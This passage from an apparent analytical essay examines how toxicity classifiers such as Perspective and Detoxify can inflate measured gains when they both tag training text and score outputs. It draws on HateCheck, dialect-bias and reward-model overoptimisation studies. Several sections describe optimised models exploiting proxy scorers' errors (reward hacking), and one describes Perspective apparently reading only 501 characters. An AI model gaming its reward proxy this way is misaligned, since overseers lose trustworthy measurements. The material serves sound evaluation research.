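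The classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate may also differ between the two kinds of text, as Perspective's lower agreement with human raters on GPT-2 text suggested. Welbl and colleagues describe one mechanical cause, which is that cutting a continuation off after 20 tokens can leave a word fragment that looks like a swear word and triggers the classifier. Automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings on longer continuations.

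The measured rate of zero also requires the classifier's mistakes to follow patterns a language model can learn. If the mistakes were scattered at random, the model could learn only that about 1% of "good" text is toxic. It would write new toxic text at that rate, and the classifier would flag 80% of it along with 2% of the harmless outputs. The measured rate would be 2.8%, a 2.1-fold fall, while the real fall would be 4.7-fold. Circular scoring therefore exaggerates success when the classifier systematically misjudges certain kinds of text, but understates it when the errors are random.

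In this example, only inherited labelling errors inflate the score. A study can inflate it further by using the score to choose thresholds and settings, or by using an optimisation method that searches for text the classifier misjudges.

### Choosing settings by their score

When researchers try several settings and keep the one with the best score, some of that setting's advantage is luck. Suppose five thresholds all produce models with a measured toxic rate of exactly 1%, and researchers estimate each rate from 4,096 samples. Chance alone moves each estimate by about 0.16 percentage points, so the lowest of the five will average about 0.82%. Reporting that figure would exaggerate the improvement by roughly a fifth. Korbak and colleagues chose their threshold partly by Detoxify score, but an effect this size would explain very little of a thirteenfold difference.

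Neuroscientists call a similar mistake "double dipping", which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to define what to test and then to test it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) reviewed all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. It found the mistake in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell.

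Their demonstration used scans of people judging pictures of objects. The researchers used all of the data to select the points in the scans that responded differently between conditions. They then split the data in two and tested whether one half could predict which task a person was doing and what kind of object they were looking at. Accuracy was above 90% for both, where guessing would give 50%. But they got equivalent results when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the points using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to chance. On the real scans, the task result disappeared, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

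So the same circular procedure had produced one false finding and exaggerated a real one. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's argument might not depend on the distorted analysis and many distortions might be small.

The remedy in neuroscience is to select with one set of data and test with another, which works because the noise in the two sets is unrelated. Fresh samples from a tagged language model would likewise remove the luck in choosing a threshold, but not the inherited errors, because a classifier that misses veiled threats in the first 4,096 samples will also miss them in the next 4,096.

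### Optimising against an imperfect score

Scores may be most inflated when a procedure searches for high-scoring text. The best measurements come from research on reward models, classifiers that predict which of two answers a person would prefer and are used to train chatbots. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its output the gold score. They used it to label which answer in each pair was better, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the proxies and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

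One method was best-of-n sampling, which has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the model to raise that score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

To express how far optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much a model's outputs have shifted from their original distribution. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

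gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
gold score = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the damage set in later. Making the language model larger, from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters, hardly changed the gap between proxy and gold scores.

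One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results on single questions are noisy, though, and with n = 30,000 the proxy picked an answer about potholes with a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge".

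The same pattern appears in recent training methods. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model, with rewards from a grader that checked its answers against lists of criteria. On medical questions outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

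Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score.

### Why one pass of tagging exerts less pressure

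Tagging also selects text by its score, but only once and by splitting the text at a threshold, which limits how much it can multiply any particular mistake. If the tagger passes a share P of all text, a model that reproduces the passed text can write any given kind of text at most 1/P times as often as that kind appears in the full text.

A form of abuse might make up one text in 1,000 and get the classifier's lowest toxicity score. In the worked example, the tagger passes 94.1% of the text, so this abuse rises to 1.06 in 1,000 of the passed texts. In the NVIDIA study by Prabhumoye and colleagues, about 35% of samples were eligible for the non-toxic tag, so it could rise to at most 2.9 in 1,000 of the tagged samples. With best-of-1,000 sampling, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate contains this abuse. The classifier would then choose that candidate or another with an equally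 low score. Reinforcement learning can make such abuse even more common, because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

The divergence leads to a similar conclusion. A model that exactly reproduces the passed text diverges from the original distribution by −log P. In the worked example, this is 0.06 nats, less than the 0.19 nats from choosing the better of two samples. For the NVIDIA threshold, it is 1.05 nats, about the same as choosing the best of seven. Gao and colleagues' experiments went up to 10 nats.

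These comparisons are rough. Gao and colleagues caution against using the divergence to compare different methods, because a very small, well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's behaviour. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that a method can exploit an error without diverging much if the error is already common in the original output. Inherited labelling errors fit this description, because the training text already contains the missed abuse under the "good" tag.

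Research on machine translation compares selecting training data with selecting outputs more directly. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of using the same automatic quality metric both to improve a translation system and to evaluate it. In one experiment, they used a metric to pick 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. In the other, they did not change the training, but had a system write 20 candidate translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose one.

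Using a metric to select training data mildly distorted the evaluation. In English-to-Chinese translation, for each of the three metrics used for selection, the system trained on data selected with that metric scored highest on it. But selection improved scores on most metrics, and data selected with one of the three, CometKiwi, improved results on all nine metrics tested. Using a metric to select among finished translations caused more distortion. Selecting with the COMET metric raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU, an older metric that counts matching words, from 44.5 to 40.2. The distortion also appeared when Pombal and colleagues compared COMET with human ratings.

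The data filter was the more selective step, keeping fewer than one example in 100 while the other method kept one candidate in 20, so selectivity can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a model learns only general tendencies from selected training data, whereas choosing among finished outputs uses each one's exact score on the metric. If so, tagged pretraining belongs with the milder case, but a design that also uses the classifier's judgements to steer generation, as the search procedure in Maini and colleagues' study does indirectly, is closer to the more harmful one.

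Nobody appears to have measured the overoptimisation curve for tagging. Gao and colleagues list decision transformers, which learn to produce actions that match a requested reward, among the methods still to be studied. Korbak and colleagues describe their own method as mirroring decision transformers. The nearest theoretical result is in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which analyses keeping only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold. The result applies as the threshold rises without limit, which is far from the case of a tagger with a fixed cut-off. In that limit, true quality rises too if extreme scoring errors are rare enough, but the gains vanish if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning very large ones are comparatively common.

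### The latest scaling law

A 2026 follow-up makes it possible to estimate how much optimisation a given proxy can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived the largest true gain achievable with a proxy trained on M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats. It grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Optimising harder still brings real improvement while K is well below log M, but once K passes log M, it can only exploit the proxy's errors.

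They tested the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the main finding that extra data helps less as the dataset grows. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

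For a classifier trained on 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6. The 0.06 to 1.05 nats calculated above for tagging are far below that, so the proxy score and the true score should rise together. Toxicity classifiers learn from rated comments rather than comparisons, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that overoptimisation is a minor problem for tagged pretraining. The analogy doesn't cover errors in the human labels, because both scaling studies use another model as the gold standard. Gao and colleagues note that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

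### The case for same-classifier scores

For tag control, the tagger's score is the correct measurement. In the worked example, the measured rate of 1.0% is the share of outputs that resemble "bad" text, and interpreting it doesn't require p, s or f. A poor score is informative too. When Gehman and colleagues found that tags barely lowered the Perspective score, they could conclude without human raters that the method had failed at its own task.

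A good score is also some evidence that the text has become less toxic to people. In the worked example, the true rate falls by nearly two-thirds, although the classifier overstates the improvement. More generally, under the same assumptions, perfect tag-following lowers the true toxic rate whenever s is greater than f, which means the classifier flags toxic text more often than harmless text.

Gao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about noise. If a proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a fixed share of any gain from selection is real. That share is the variance of the true scores divided by the combined variance of the true scores and the noise. If the true scores have three times the variance of the noise, 75% of the apparent gain is real. The true score therefore keeps rising with the proxy. The researchers attribute the fall in true score in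 their experiments mainly to optimisation that pushed the outputs outside the range of text the proxy was trained on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise suggests that noise is the first problem to appear as optimisation increases, and that failures at the extremes come later.

### When the score misleads most

Low sensitivity does the most damage. The next table keeps p at 5%, f at 2% and the share of outputs that resemble "bad" text at 1%, and varies only s:

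| Sensitivity | Measured rate before tagging | True rate after tagging | Apparent reduction | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.7% | 0.98% | 6.7-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 0.80 | 5.9% | 1.73% | 5.9-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.50 | 4.4% | 3.16% | 4.4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 0.20 | 2.9% | 4.42% | 2.9-fold | 1.1-fold |

In the bottom row, measured toxicity falls by almost two-thirds, but the true rate falls by only 12%. The measured rate after tagging is 1.0% in every row, so that figure alone can't reveal the overstatement. Sensitivity also varies between kinds of abuse, so a classifier with good average sensitivity can still be in the bottom row for one kind.

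Very low measured rates can also exaggerate improvement. A fall in the measured rate from 0.5% to 0.1% looks like a fivefold improvement, but in the first example the true rate falls only from 1.40% to 1.13%. Korbak and colleagues found that the Detoxify score of their tagged model fell throughout training with no clear sign of levelling off, and suggested that more training data would lower it further. The score may well keep falling, but if their classifier has blind spots like the one in the example, the later reductions would make less and less difference to a reader of the text. Their figures are average scores, not rates, so the formulas above can't convert the thirteenfold difference into a difference in true toxicity.

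Scoring with the same classifier also puts methods that didn't train on its labels at a disadvantage. Suppose a rival method lowers the true toxic rate to the same 1.73% without using the classifier, for instance by training on text selected by human editors. The classifier still catches 80% of the rival's toxic outputs and flags 2% of its harmless ones, so the rival's measured rate is 3.35%. People would find the two models equally toxic, yet the tagged model's measured rate is less than a third of the rival's. Even if the rival's true rate were 1.0%, its measured rate would be 2.8%, and it would still score worse than the tagged model.

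False alarms account for most of the rival's score. The tagged model learned to avoid producing harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags, while the rival was not trained to do so. As Wahi points out, a scorer that is wrong by the same amount for every output still ranks outputs correctly. Here the size of the error depends on which method produced the text, so the ranking can be wrong.

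## Which mistakes does the loop hide?

A circular evaluation hides the classifier's systematic errors, since a language model can learn those but not random ones. Tests have found that Perspective systematically misses some kinds of abuse and flags some kinds of harmless text.

### Testing one kind of sentence at a time

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 29 small tests for hate-speech classifiers. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless sentences that closely resemble them, such as a declaration of love for a group instead of hatred. The researchers chose what to test based on earlier research and interviews with 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. They generated most of the 3,728 sentences from templates, inserting the names of seven groups. Five trained annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers kept it only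 if at least four agreed with its intended label.

They ran Perspective on the sentences in December 2020 with a cut-off of 50%. These are some of the results:

| Kind of sentence | Hateful? | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Yes | 100% |
| Implicit insult to a group | Yes | 85% |
| Hate with digits in place of letters | Yes | 68% |
| Hate expressed with a slur | Yes | 66% |
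| Neutral mention of a group | No | 16% |
| Praise of a group | No | 46% |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | No | 72% |
| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | No | 84% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | No | 96% |

Overall, Perspective flagged 89.5% of the hateful sentences and 51.8% of the harmless ones. These figures don't estimate its sensitivity or false-positive rate on ordinary text, because the researchers chose difficult cases. The individual rows are more informative because some are so lopsided. For three of the five reclaimed slurs, Perspective flagged all 51 harmless sentences, an error regular enough for a language model to learn easily.

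The results apply only indirectly to tagged pretraining. Röttger and colleagues used Perspective's "identity attack" score because it was closest to their definition of hate speech, but the tagging studies used the toxicity score. They also left out humour because people disagree too much about which jokes are hateful. They warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks that particular weakness.

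### Abuse that passes as harmless

Classifiers have most trouble with abuse that contains no abusive words. The implicit insults in HateCheck are fairly easy to catch, since each names a group and adds something openly hostile, such as that its members belong in a zoo. More veiled remarks are harder to catch. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) tested a model that Jigsaw had built for the service. They measured how often the model scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.977 on English comments from Perspective's own traffic, but only 0.607 on covertly toxic comments, such as microaggressions, even with extra training for that task.

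Coded language causes a similar problem. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) mentions the phrase "international bankers", which can allude to an antisemitic conspiracy theory without naming Jews. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study that found Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level, and another that found it systematically misses hate speech that takes background knowledge to recognise.

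The classifier would probably give a low toxicity score to a remark that someone is surprisingly articulate for a person of their background, so the remark would get a "good" tag in training and pass in testing. A stricter tagging threshold would help only if the classifier scored such remarks at least slightly higher than ordinary text.

Prabhumoye and colleagues illustrate their method with an example that comes close to this problem. The prompt mentions a woman's quest for "facts", in scare quotes, and breaks off partway through her assertion about all African-Americans. The ordinary model continues with a crude stereotype about laziness. With the non-toxic tag, the model has her assert that African-Americans in Philadelphia have had equal treatment in voting rights. The second version is plainly less abusive, but some readers might still object that it denies discrimination, and a classifier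 that detects rudeness would not flag it for that.

The loop can also hide mistakes in languages that the classifier covers poorly. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Under the NVIDIA study's thresholds, the English word would count as toxic and the Hindi one would be on the border of the non-toxic range. This is a single word, but a broader test suggests the same weakness. On two datasets of comments that mix languages, the older Perspective models tested by Lees and colleagues scored 0.75 and 0.72 on the measure described above. Perspective was at a disadvantage there because it didn't officially support all the languages involved.

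The classifier can also overestimate toxicity. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so harmless German would lose the "good" tag too often. RealToxicityPrompts uses English prompts, so it would seldom reveal either problem, even with a perfect scorer.

How much abuse a classifier misses also depends on who judges the text. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Text that few people in general find toxic may therefore seem toxic to many of the people most often targeted by abuse.

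### Harmless text that counts as toxic

Mentions of identity are the best-known cause of false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the model had done well on its test data and that users discovered the problem later. An audit then found that raters had labelled as toxic most training comments containing terms for race, religion or gender. The classifier could therefore treat the terms as a sign of toxicity. Like a circular evaluation, the test data could not reveal the error, because it contained the same association.

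Jigsaw publicly reported the problem and worked on it, but HateCheck found that in late 2020 Perspective still flagged almost half of the sentences praising a group. Lees and colleagues report better results for the newer model in most languages. In Korean and Japanese, however, it did no better than chance at giving harmless sentences with the word for "homosexual" lower scores than toxic sentences without it.

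A bias like this can matter more in tagging than in moderation. A moderator who removes comments scoring above 0.9 won't notice if the word "gay" raises a harmless sentence's score from 0.0003 to 0.001. At the cut-off of 0.00056 that Korbak and colleagues used, the same rise changes the tag from "good" to "bad". (These scores are invented to show the effect of the threshold.)

If Perspective gives affectionate sentences about gay people a score of 0.6, a model trained on its tags learns that such sentences seldom follow the "good" tag. The model then avoids this harmless subject, which can improve its result because one false alarm among 25 continuations is enough to count a prompt against it.

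In HateCheck, Perspective wrongly flagged most sentences that condemn hate, whether they quoted it or referred to it directly. If its toxicity score is also high for such sentences, training with the "good" tag might teach a model to avoid both writing abuse and objecting to it.

For slurs, tagging might even increase the proportion of hateful uses in the unflagged text. Perspective flagged 66% of the hateful uses in HateCheck but 72% of the reclaimed ones. If a corpus contained 100 of each, about 34 hateful and 28 reclaimed uses would go unflagged. That is less than a third of the original total, but 55% of these uses would be hateful, up from half. The difference is small, and the two tests don't use the same mix of slurs, but it suggests that the classifier responds to the word much more than to how it is used.

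Perspective also rates some genres as much more toxic than others. In the NVIDIA corpus, it scored 18% of samples from one collection of books and 11% from a collection of stories at 0.5 or above. The share was under 1% for Wikipedia, GitHub and several scientific sources. Rauh and colleagues mention that books in a DeepMind corpus also had a higher average toxicity score than text closer to Perspective's training data, such as news and Wikipedia. Some of this text is presumably offensive, but a novel can also contain insults because its characters are arguing. A model could lower its toxicity score under the "non-toxic" tag partly by writing more like an encyclopaedia.

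It isn't always bad for a model to avoid text that the classifier wrongly flags as toxic. Rauh and colleagues point out that a reclaimed slur is acceptable largely because of who uses it, and that a language model never belongs to the group that reclaimed it. Readers might well prefer that the model avoid the word. But the tag also covers the rest of the sentence, and Rauh and colleagues warn that labelling every document that contains a reclaimed slur as harmful would probably make a model worse at the language around the slur.

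### What detoxification did to dialect and identity

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured the cost of such false alarms for four detoxification methods, though tagged pretraining was not one of them. They applied each method to a medium-sized version of GPT-2:

- DAPT continues the model's training on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes.
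- GeDi combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on toxicity data.
- Filtering generates ten continuations and keeps the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

All four used comments and labels from one of the Jigsaw competitions that also supplied Detoxify's training data. The researchers removed comments that between 10% and 50% of raters called toxic, so disputed cases had little influence.

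They then measured perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 60 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely tokens. The test used pairs of tweets, one in African-American English and the other an equivalent in what the paper calls White-aligned English. A separate set of 1,000 tweets mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Filtering leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so it isn't in the results:

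| Text | GPT-2 | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White-aligned | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Non-toxic, White-aligned | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Non-toxic, African-American English | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Non-toxic, identity mentions | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

Perplexity rose by a factor of 3.0 to 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity mentions, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 on non-toxic White-aligned tweets. All three methods raised perplexity by a larger factor on the tweets with identity mentions than on toxic White-aligned tweets, though only PPLM did so by a wide margin (4.3 against 2.3).

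All three detoxification methods widened GPT-2's perplexity gap between African-American English and White-aligned English, but not by much in proportion. Before any detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English. DAPT multiplied perplexity by 2.8 on that dialect and 2.5 on White-aligned English, PPLM by 2.2 and 2.1, and GeDi by 1.7 and 1.5.

The gap widened far more when Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength. The ratio between the two dialects' perplexities rose from 3.1 with no detoxification to 3.9, 11.1, 25.9 and finally 384.5. The table above uses a weak setting of 0.3 because GeDi's default of 30 made perplexity almost infinite. The model may therefore have been predicting both dialects very badly at the highest strengths tested.

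Crowd workers found the same tendency in generated text. The researchers used the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts, and three workers compared each detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2. They judged the detoxified text less toxic but generally worse in fluency, style and relevance to the topic, and the drop was larger for African-American English. Relevance suffered most, and workers preferred GeDi's continuations on that measure only half as often for African-American English prompts as for White-aligned ones.

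The study's results are probably conservative because the researchers used Perspective to separate toxic from non-toxic tweets. This kept harmless tweets about minorities that Perspective wrongly flags out of the identity test, and a model trained on similar labels would be most likely to avoid those tweets. However, the researchers acknowledge that some of the general decline came from training on news comments and testing on tweets.

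They attribute the bias to the labels. Crowd workers who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and much real abuse mentions minorities. They therefore expected models trained with control tags to have the same problem, but didn't test any. Prabhumoye and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to filter, but none of the tests in their NVIDIA study compares dialects. There is therefore good reason to expect the bias in the tagged models discussed here, but it hasn't been measured.

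Perplexity might also be the wrong measure for detecting it. Suppose 20% of the sentences in a dialect would pass the tagger, compared with 94% of all sentences, and a model has learned the tags perfectly. Under the "good" tag, it should write the dialect about a fifth as often as it otherwise would, since 0.20/0.94 is 0.21. But perplexity averages over tokens, so a fivefold drop in the probability of a 20-token sentence raises it by only about 8%. A dialect could become much rarer in a tagged model's output with little change in perplexity, the measure that Xu and colleagues used, so a repeat of their study should also count how often the dialect appears.

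### Tagging one length of text and scoring another

Some errors arise because the tagger and the scorer read different amounts of text. Korbak and colleagues tagged single sentences but scored whole samples of up to 128 tokens. In an example from Rauh and colleagues, "They should all be killed" sounds murderous unless the previous sentence explains that "they" are computer experiments with a bug. A tagger that reads one sentence at a time would probably mark it "bad".

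Splitting text into sentences can also hide abuse. In one HateCheck test, the first sentence calls some people stupid and the second says which group they belong to. Perspective caught every example when it scored both sentences together. A sentence-level tagger would score a mild insult with no group attached, then a reference to a group with no insult. Both could pass under a lenient threshold.

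The Korbak evaluation was slightly less circular than it looks, because Detoxify tagged the training text sentence by sentence but scored whole samples at the end. With that extra context, it might detect insults that it would have missed during tagging. It would still miss any abuse that it cannot detect in full context.

RealToxicityPrompts has the opposite problem, because the scored text can be shorter than the passage that gives it meaning. Perspective scores the continuation, which is at most 20 tokens long, without the prompt. If the prompt ends with the name of an ethnic group and the model adds "belong in a zoo", Perspective scores only the added phrase, which could refer to animals. In the NVIDIA study, by contrast, the tagger received 2,000 tokens at a time. Rauh and colleagues doubt that Perspective gives meaningful scores to generated text that differs greatly from its training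 comments in length, topic or style.

### The 501-character limit

*Hacker's Paradise*, a 2023 study by Talas and Hutchings of music on a cybercrime forum, gives evidence that Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a text. They scored 1,888 posts of song lyrics with Perspective and read 120 of those that scored below 0.75. They judged 52 of these insulting, including one full of swear words that had scored only 0.18. That post had a few mild lines of commentary before the lyrics. When the researchers deleted those lines, the score rose to 0.63.

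They then put harmless filler text of various lengths in front of all 120 posts. The scores fell as the filler got longer, and once it reached 501 characters, every post received the same score as the filler alone. Even a filler of 501 blank spaces gave every post a score of 0.14. Perspective's documentation allowed requests of up to 20 kilobytes, and its responses indicated that the score covered the entire text. The researchers reported this to Google as a bug.

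This convincingly shows that the limit existed when they ran their tests, but it doesn't show when the limit began. The NVIDIA paper, which cites Perspective's documentation as of October 2022, is slightly older. The model that Lees and colleagues describe trained on sequences of at most 512 bytes. An ordinary English character takes one byte, so a limit of about 500 characters would be natural for that model. But Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 only for ten newly added languages and planned to move the others over later, so English scores in 2022 could have come from either the old system or the new one.

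The NVIDIA team scored ten documents both whole and in pieces, but the comparison doesn't settle whether Perspective read only the first 501 characters. If it did, a whole document and its first piece should get the same score, which lets us calculate what the remaining pieces must have averaged. For all ten documents, that average falls between 0 and 1, the range of possible scores. The data therefore fit the limit, but they would also fit a classifier that read everything and responded differently to long texts.

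If the limit did apply to the NVIDIA study, an abusive passage at a random place in an otherwise clean sample would have had roughly a 5% chance of falling within the 100 or so tokens that Perspective read. Otherwise, the sample could have been tagged non-toxic. This would be less of a problem for text with a consistent tone, which Talas and Hutchings note is usual in song lyrics. The filtered model would also have been affected, because abuse after the opening would have stayed in its training data.

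The benchmark probably wouldn't reveal any of this. In the test, the model receives the tag and half a sentence of prompt, then writes at most 20 tokens. All of that normally fits within the first 100 tokens after the tag, the stretch that the tags described accurately. A model could do well there and lose control further on, and only a test with much longer outputs would detect that.

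## Does a second classifier break the circle?

The easiest way to check a tagged model is to score its output again with a second classifier. This helps only if the second classifier catches what the tagger missed. Two classifiers with different owners and architectures can still miss the same veiled insult.

The tagger and the scorer should be conditionally independent. Once we know whether a text is truly toxic, learning that the tagger misjudged it should not help us predict whether the scorer will too. We have to condition on the truth because two accurate classifiers agree on most texts just by being right. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that they share errors, and no evidence that they don't.

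### What an independent scorer would measure

In the running example, perfect tag-following lowers the true toxic rate 4.7-fold, from 5% to 1.06%, and the tagger measures zero.

Suppose a second classifier has the same error rates as the tagger, 80% sensitivity and 2% false positives, but makes its errors independently. Like the tagger, it flags 5.9% of ordinary text. Of every 1,000 ordinary texts, the tagger passes 941. The second classifier flags eight of the ten toxic texts among these and about 19 of the 931 harmless ones, or 2.8% in total. The apparent reduction is 2.1-fold, less than half the real reduction.

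The false alarms, which make up about 19 of the 27 flags, cause this understatement. Even if the model never wrote anything toxic, this scorer would still flag 2% of its output, so it could never show more than about a threefold reduction.

Low sensitivity does the most damage in a circular evaluation, but it matters much less for an independent scorer. If the scorer had no false alarms, the apparent reduction would equal the real one at any sensitivity, because the scorer would miss the same proportion of toxic text before and after tagging. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the apparent reduction is 4.3-fold at 80% sensitivity and still 4.0-fold at 40%. Raising sensitivity to 95% while leaving false positives at 2% gives only 2.2-fold. A second scorer should therefore be one that rarely flags harmless text, even if it misses a good deal of abuse. (Researchers who know a scorer's error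 rates can also correct for them.)

An independent scorer also makes comparisons with rival methods fair. In the earlier comparison, the tagger scored a tagged model at 1.0% and an equally toxic rival at 3.35%. An independent scorer with the same error rates would score both at 3.35%.

Real pairs of classifiers fall somewhere between full independence and identical errors. To see what happens there, suppose the scorer copies the tagger's verdict on a certain share of texts and judges the rest independently. Its overall error rates stay the same, and so does the real reduction of 4.7-fold:

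| Share of verdicts copied | Agreement with tagger on ordinary text | Measured rate after tagging | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 2.8% | 2.1-fold |
| 50% | 97.3% | 1.4% | 4.2-fold |
| 80% | 98.9% | 0.57% | 10.4-fold |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | unlimited |

A second classifier can understate or overstate the improvement, depending on how many of the tagger's verdicts it copies. If it copied about 56% of them, it would measure the improvement correctly by accident, because the shared errors would cancel out the effect of the false alarms.

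Overall agreement barely distinguishes these cases, since it varies by only five percentage points. A much better test is to collect toxic texts that the tagger passed and measure the share that the scorer also passes. In the four rows, that share would be 20%, 60%, 84% and 100%. People have to identify the toxic texts, because the tagger can't detect its own misses.

### The shared ancestry of Detoxify and Perspective

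Detoxify and Perspective are the obvious classifiers to check against each other because almost every study in this field already uses one of them, but they are closely related.

Detoxify is based on three Jigsaw competitions. The 2018 competition used Wikipedia comments, the 2019 one used Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, and the 2020 one combined the two. Unitary says it first trained the "unbiased" model on the 2019 data alone, then added the 2018 data in a September 2021 update. On the 2019 competition's measure, the updated model scores 93.74, compared with 94.73 for the winning entry. It therefore reproduces Jigsaw's labels almost as well as the winning entry did, including any errors in them.

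Perspective has the same origins as Detoxify. It came out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Jigsaw trained later versions on far more text, about 38 million records, but has not fully documented the sources, the annotators or the labelling procedure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Perspective's training data Detoxify shares.

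The two classifiers also inherit Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, which seems to require that a comment be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues, however, report that the annotation scheme let raters apply the label for either reason alone. If so, a crude joke that would drive nobody away could be labeled toxic in both classifiers' training data, and their agreement that it is toxic would not make it so under Jigsaw's published definition.

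To reduce false alarms over identity terms, Unitary trained the "unbiased" model with labels for nine identities, such as "muslim", "black" and "female". But these labels record whom a comment mentions, not the dialect it is written in, so they would do little to stop the classifier from mistaking African-American English for abuse, a weakness that Perspective shares.

Using Perspective to check the model that Korbak and colleagues trained on Detoxify-tagged text would still be worthwhile. Their cut-off of 0.00056 separates sentences by tiny differences in score, and many of those differences are probably quirks of one network. Perspective is unlikely to have the same quirks, but it would probably repeat errors that come from the raters, the definition of toxicity, or reading comments without their context.

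### Degrees of dependence

When the tagger also scores the model, the scorer has all of the tagger's errors. A scorer trained on the tagger's output has almost all of the tagger's systematic errors, but this arrangement is easy to overlook because the tagger and scorer are separate models.

Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, placed a second model between Perspective and the language model being detoxified. Their method fine-tunes an already trained model and uses no tags, but the chain of labels is similar. Meta's Llama-7B wrote continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and any that Perspective scored above 0.1 counted as toxic. A smaller auxiliary model then learned to predict from an unfinished text whether Perspective would rate the finished text as toxic. Fine-tuning pushed Llama towards words that the auxiliary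 model predicted would lead to non-toxic text. The researchers repeated this process for five rounds.

Perspective then scored the resulting model's output on 5,000 other prompts, and the average score fell from 0.315 to 0.261. In a parallel experiment, a classifier released with ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset about implicit hate speech, supplied both the labels and the scores. The share of toxic output fell from 23.0% to 10.9%.

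The auxiliary model adds no independence in either experiment. It learned from Perspective which text is acceptable, so it has no basis for detecting abuse that Perspective misses. Its own errors only make it a less accurate copy. Using it as a second scorer would mostly repeat Perspective's scoring.

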